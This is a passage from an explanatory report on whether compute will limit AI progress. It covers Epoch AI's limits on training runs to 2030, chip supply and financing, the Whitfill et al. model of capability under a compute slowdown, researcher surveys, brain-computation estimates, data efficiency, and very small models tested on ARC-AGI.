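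| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. To reach it by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's release, somewhat slower than the recent trend.

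The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, this required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* gets a similar figure, 9 gigawatts, by extending the growth of the largest systems to 2030.

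Latency matters because some steps in training must happen in sequence. Each batch of text must pass through the model's layers in order, and the parameters must be updated before the next batch starts. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size this helps less and less. A big enough run would therefore take too long however many chips it had.

The data constraint is tighter than the wide range suggests. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the range. The range also includes images, audio, video and repeated text.

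These figures describe what a sufficiently motivated company could do. The estimate for training across many sites assumes that one company gets a third of US AI power and puts 80% of its share into a single run. But Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* finds that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI power. Replacing the 80% with a third cuts the central estimate from 8 gigawatts to a little over 3, enough for about 10²⁹ FLOP.

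### Supply in 2026

Chip supply is growing quickly, but more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these could reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

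Developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's compute grew fivefold a year, the growth rate of the largest training runs, while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double each year and reach at least 80% by the end of 2028. Growth in training runs will therefore have to slow within a few years, unless chip production speeds up or developers put much more of their compute into single runs. They have some room to put more into single runs, since final runs take a small part of their research budgets.

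Individual sites don't yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Its electricity use has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger sites will take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but one to two years is typical, and sites ten times that size often take several years. The article forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI's list projected that it would reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, so construction plans have sped up, although nobody has finished a site that large.

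Experts disagree about whether money will run out first. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its account of a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. It puts the investment needed to meet projected demand in 2030 at almost $7 trillion. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in late 2026, so further growth would probably require more borrowing. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors' confidence could still change quickly, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might fall below trend.

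### What a slowdown would do to capability

If growth in compute slows, the effect on capability depends on how much progress in methods also requires growing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that such progress depends heavily on compute growth. They measure capability by METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

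Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The first equation makes capability depend on effective compute. In the second, β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Neither equation includes researchers' labour, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency can keep growing exponentially only if experiment compute does too.

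If training and experiment compute grow together, and F is a power law with exponent γ, the model simplifies to:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon, which would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Adding human researchers to the model reduces this fall in the growth rate only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

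Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but share a method. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. The evidence is thin, because they tested only two families and inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models.

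For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because AI reaches less of the way to them before the slowdown begins.

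The exact dates matter less than the model's assumption that no number of automated researchers could make up for missing experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the model unless compute for experiments grew faster. If AI labour was the main cause of the speed-up, the forecast probably overstates the delay.

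### What researchers say limits them

Researchers have often said that compute isn't their main problem. CSET's 2023 report *The Main Resource is the Human* presented a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States. The conference version, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), reports that CSET drew on about 27,000 people who had published in leading journals and conferences, plus nearly 4,000 people in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities.

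In the survey, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. But in the previous two years, a lack of compute had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes, though 43% had never rejected one for this reason.

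Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future:

| Driver of AI progress | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* reports that CSET warned this might reflect researchers' own interests, because they tend to find new ideas more satisfying than brute force. Sutton had made much the same complaint.

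The survey describes the field before ChatGPT, when most people in it weren't trying to build the most capable systems. Micah Musser, who worked on both the forecast and the survey, urged policymakers to consider the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible advice on research funding, but the claim about compute mostly concerns those models. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough of it.

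Newer evidence is weak. Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports that 15% of practitioners named compute and other resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, while 30% named human feedback. Prolific sells access to people who provide such feedback, and the question did not cover work on making models more capable.

### The brain as an existence proof

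The human brain is the best evidence that a learning method that needs much less computation is possible. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation would match the brain. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals crossing the connections between neurons, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second, by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

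Multiplying these speeds by the 570 million seconds in 18 years gives a rough figure for the compute that goes into raising an adult.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 18 years (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1/88,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 1/880 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 1/9 |
| 10²¹ | 5.7 × 10²⁹ | 1,100 times as much |

At Carlsmith's central figure, the total is about the same as Chinchilla's training compute. For several years, therefore, developers have probably had enough compute to train something as capable as a person but lacked the method. Carlsmith stressed that the right software might be very hard to create. We can't infer from the brain how many experiments it would take to find that software, and evolution needed an enormous number.

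Compute would still be useful under such a method, but developers would use it to run more digital workers, or faster ones, rather than to build a better model. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it is equivalent to two or three H100s at the speed they reach in training. The chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could then run about 700,000 digital workers, and a rival with a tenth of the chips could run a tenth as many. The leadership reading could therefore fail for the quality of a single system but still hold for how much work a developer's systems could do.

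### Learning from less data

People also learn from far less text than language models do. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million words by adulthood, at about 2,000 words an hour. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times that number.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rejects the objection that evolution did most of the training before birth. He says the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold a trained network of that kind. He thinks evolution is more like a developer who chose good training settings and a good measure of error, while the learning itself happens within each lifetime. Evolution also can't explain why trained models still need so many examples of each new skill, when an educated person can pick up another programming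 language without a hundred teachers.

The other objection is that the comparison ignores everything people see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun has argued in talks that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. Patel puts all sensory input by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to about a thousandfold. He doubts that this input explains human intelligence, because people born blind or deaf receive much less of it and are just as intelligent. That is a good reason to think no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that sensory input as a whole is unimportant, because everyone grows up with some.

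A method that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less compute. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each word a person takes in before adulthood. Patel's rough figure for the size of frontier models is five trillion parameters, and training a model that used all of them on every token would take 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. The brain may therefore use a hundred times as much computation per word, although at the low end of Carlsmith's range the two are about equal. On a small scale, Kim and colleagues also used more compute to get more out of a limited amount of text, by training large ensembles.

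Better data efficiency could even make compute more useful. Developers are running short of new text, and many jobs produce too few examples to train on. If models could learn from those few examples, developers would have more to train them on. Patel adds that developers can afford inefficient training anyway, because they train a model once and can spread the cost over billions of uses.

### Sutskever, LeCun and very small models

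Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending and a new age of research was beginning. He argued that another hundredfold increase in scale would improve today's models without transforming them, because they generalise much worse than people. He pointed out that AlexNet and the transformer had each needed few chips to develop. But he also said that more compute helps a developer build the very best system, particularly when everyone is using the same approach. His position therefore challenges the scaling of current methods, but does little to challenge the view that compute matters for building the leading system once others have copied a new method.

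LeCun goes further and expects language models to be a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world works by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next, instead of every pixel or word. This could save computation by ignoring unpredictable details, but so far his approach uses a lot of data. V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta built this way in 2025, trained on over a million hours of video, about ten times as many hours as a person is awake before turning 18. If LeCun is right, developers may have wasted much of their spending on language models, but they could use most of the same chips to train the replacement.

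Two very small models seemed to offer more direct evidence in 2025. At the time, their reported scores beat those of many large language models on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The start-up Sapient Intelligence reported about 40% for its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported 45% for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million.

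ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, checked both models on puzzles it doesn't publish. Their scores fell to about 32% and 40%, which is still high for models of this size. But ARC Prize found that the first model's hierarchical design did little better than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Much more of the model's success came from revising its answer repeatedly and from training on the worked examples supplied with the test puzzles. Each model can solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on, and large general models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2025.

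These models save a great deal of compute on a narrow task, as chess programs did after Deep Blue. They get part of their accuracy by running a tiny network many times on each puzzle, using extra computation to make up for having few parameters. If the technique worked in a general model, developers could apply it to larger networks and run more rounds of revision, and those with the most chips could do more of both.
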